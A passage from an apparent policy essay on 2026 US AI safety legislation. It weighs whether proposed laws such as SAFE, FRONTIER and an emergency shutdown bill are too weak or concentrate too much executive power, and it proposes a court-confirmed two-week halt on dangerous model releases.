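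Regulators also need tests that work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. The auditors whom companies must hire under the accord by the end of December face the same difficulty. They can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but that provides little evidence about whether the procedures would catch a dangerous model.

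Some critics think a weak law could be worse than none. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably makes a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. He also fears that passing it would prevent stronger laws. That fear is persuasive if Congress rarely returns to a subject after passing a law on it. But requiring the government to convince a court is also the draft's best protection against a president who wants to block a model for political reasons.

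### Or do they concentrate too much power?

Under SAFE, evaluators inside each company would give the government early knowledge of what the most capable models could do. The Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss, could also block a release. A president might therefore threaten to block a company's next model unless it helped him watch his opponents. Such pressure is plausible, since the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance.

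*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, presents SAFE as more restrained. It describes the emergency power as "targeted," reserves it for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and promises due process. The protection this gives will depend on who decides that a danger is serious, how quickly a company can appeal, and whether the order expires automatically.

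A separate bill from July would let a different department, Homeland Security, order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Homeland Security also runs immigration enforcement, so it might have to decide whether to shut down a model that people were using to document the department's own conduct.

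Regulation can also strengthen the largest companies. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with $100 million would spend half. FRONTIER's July version tried to limit this by applying its rules on independent verification to very large developers, while having every developer of advanced models publish reports. A weakness of the accord is that six companies and the president agreed on it without a vote in Congress or any formal say for smaller companies and the public.

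Both criticisms can be true, because a law can take effect too late to control a fast transition and still leave the government with broad powers afterwards. Simply making the law stronger or weaker would fix one problem and worsen the other.

American courts already have a procedure that avoids part of this conflict. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, before hearing the other side, but under federal rules it normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side consents to an extension. A law on AI could let an official halt a model at once and require a court to confirm the order within two weeks. This would keep a dangerous model out of use during the legal dispute and limit a mistaken or malicious order to two weeks. The law would also have to forbid the official from issuing the same order again without new evidence. It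 would still work only for models that a company controlled, since no court can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.
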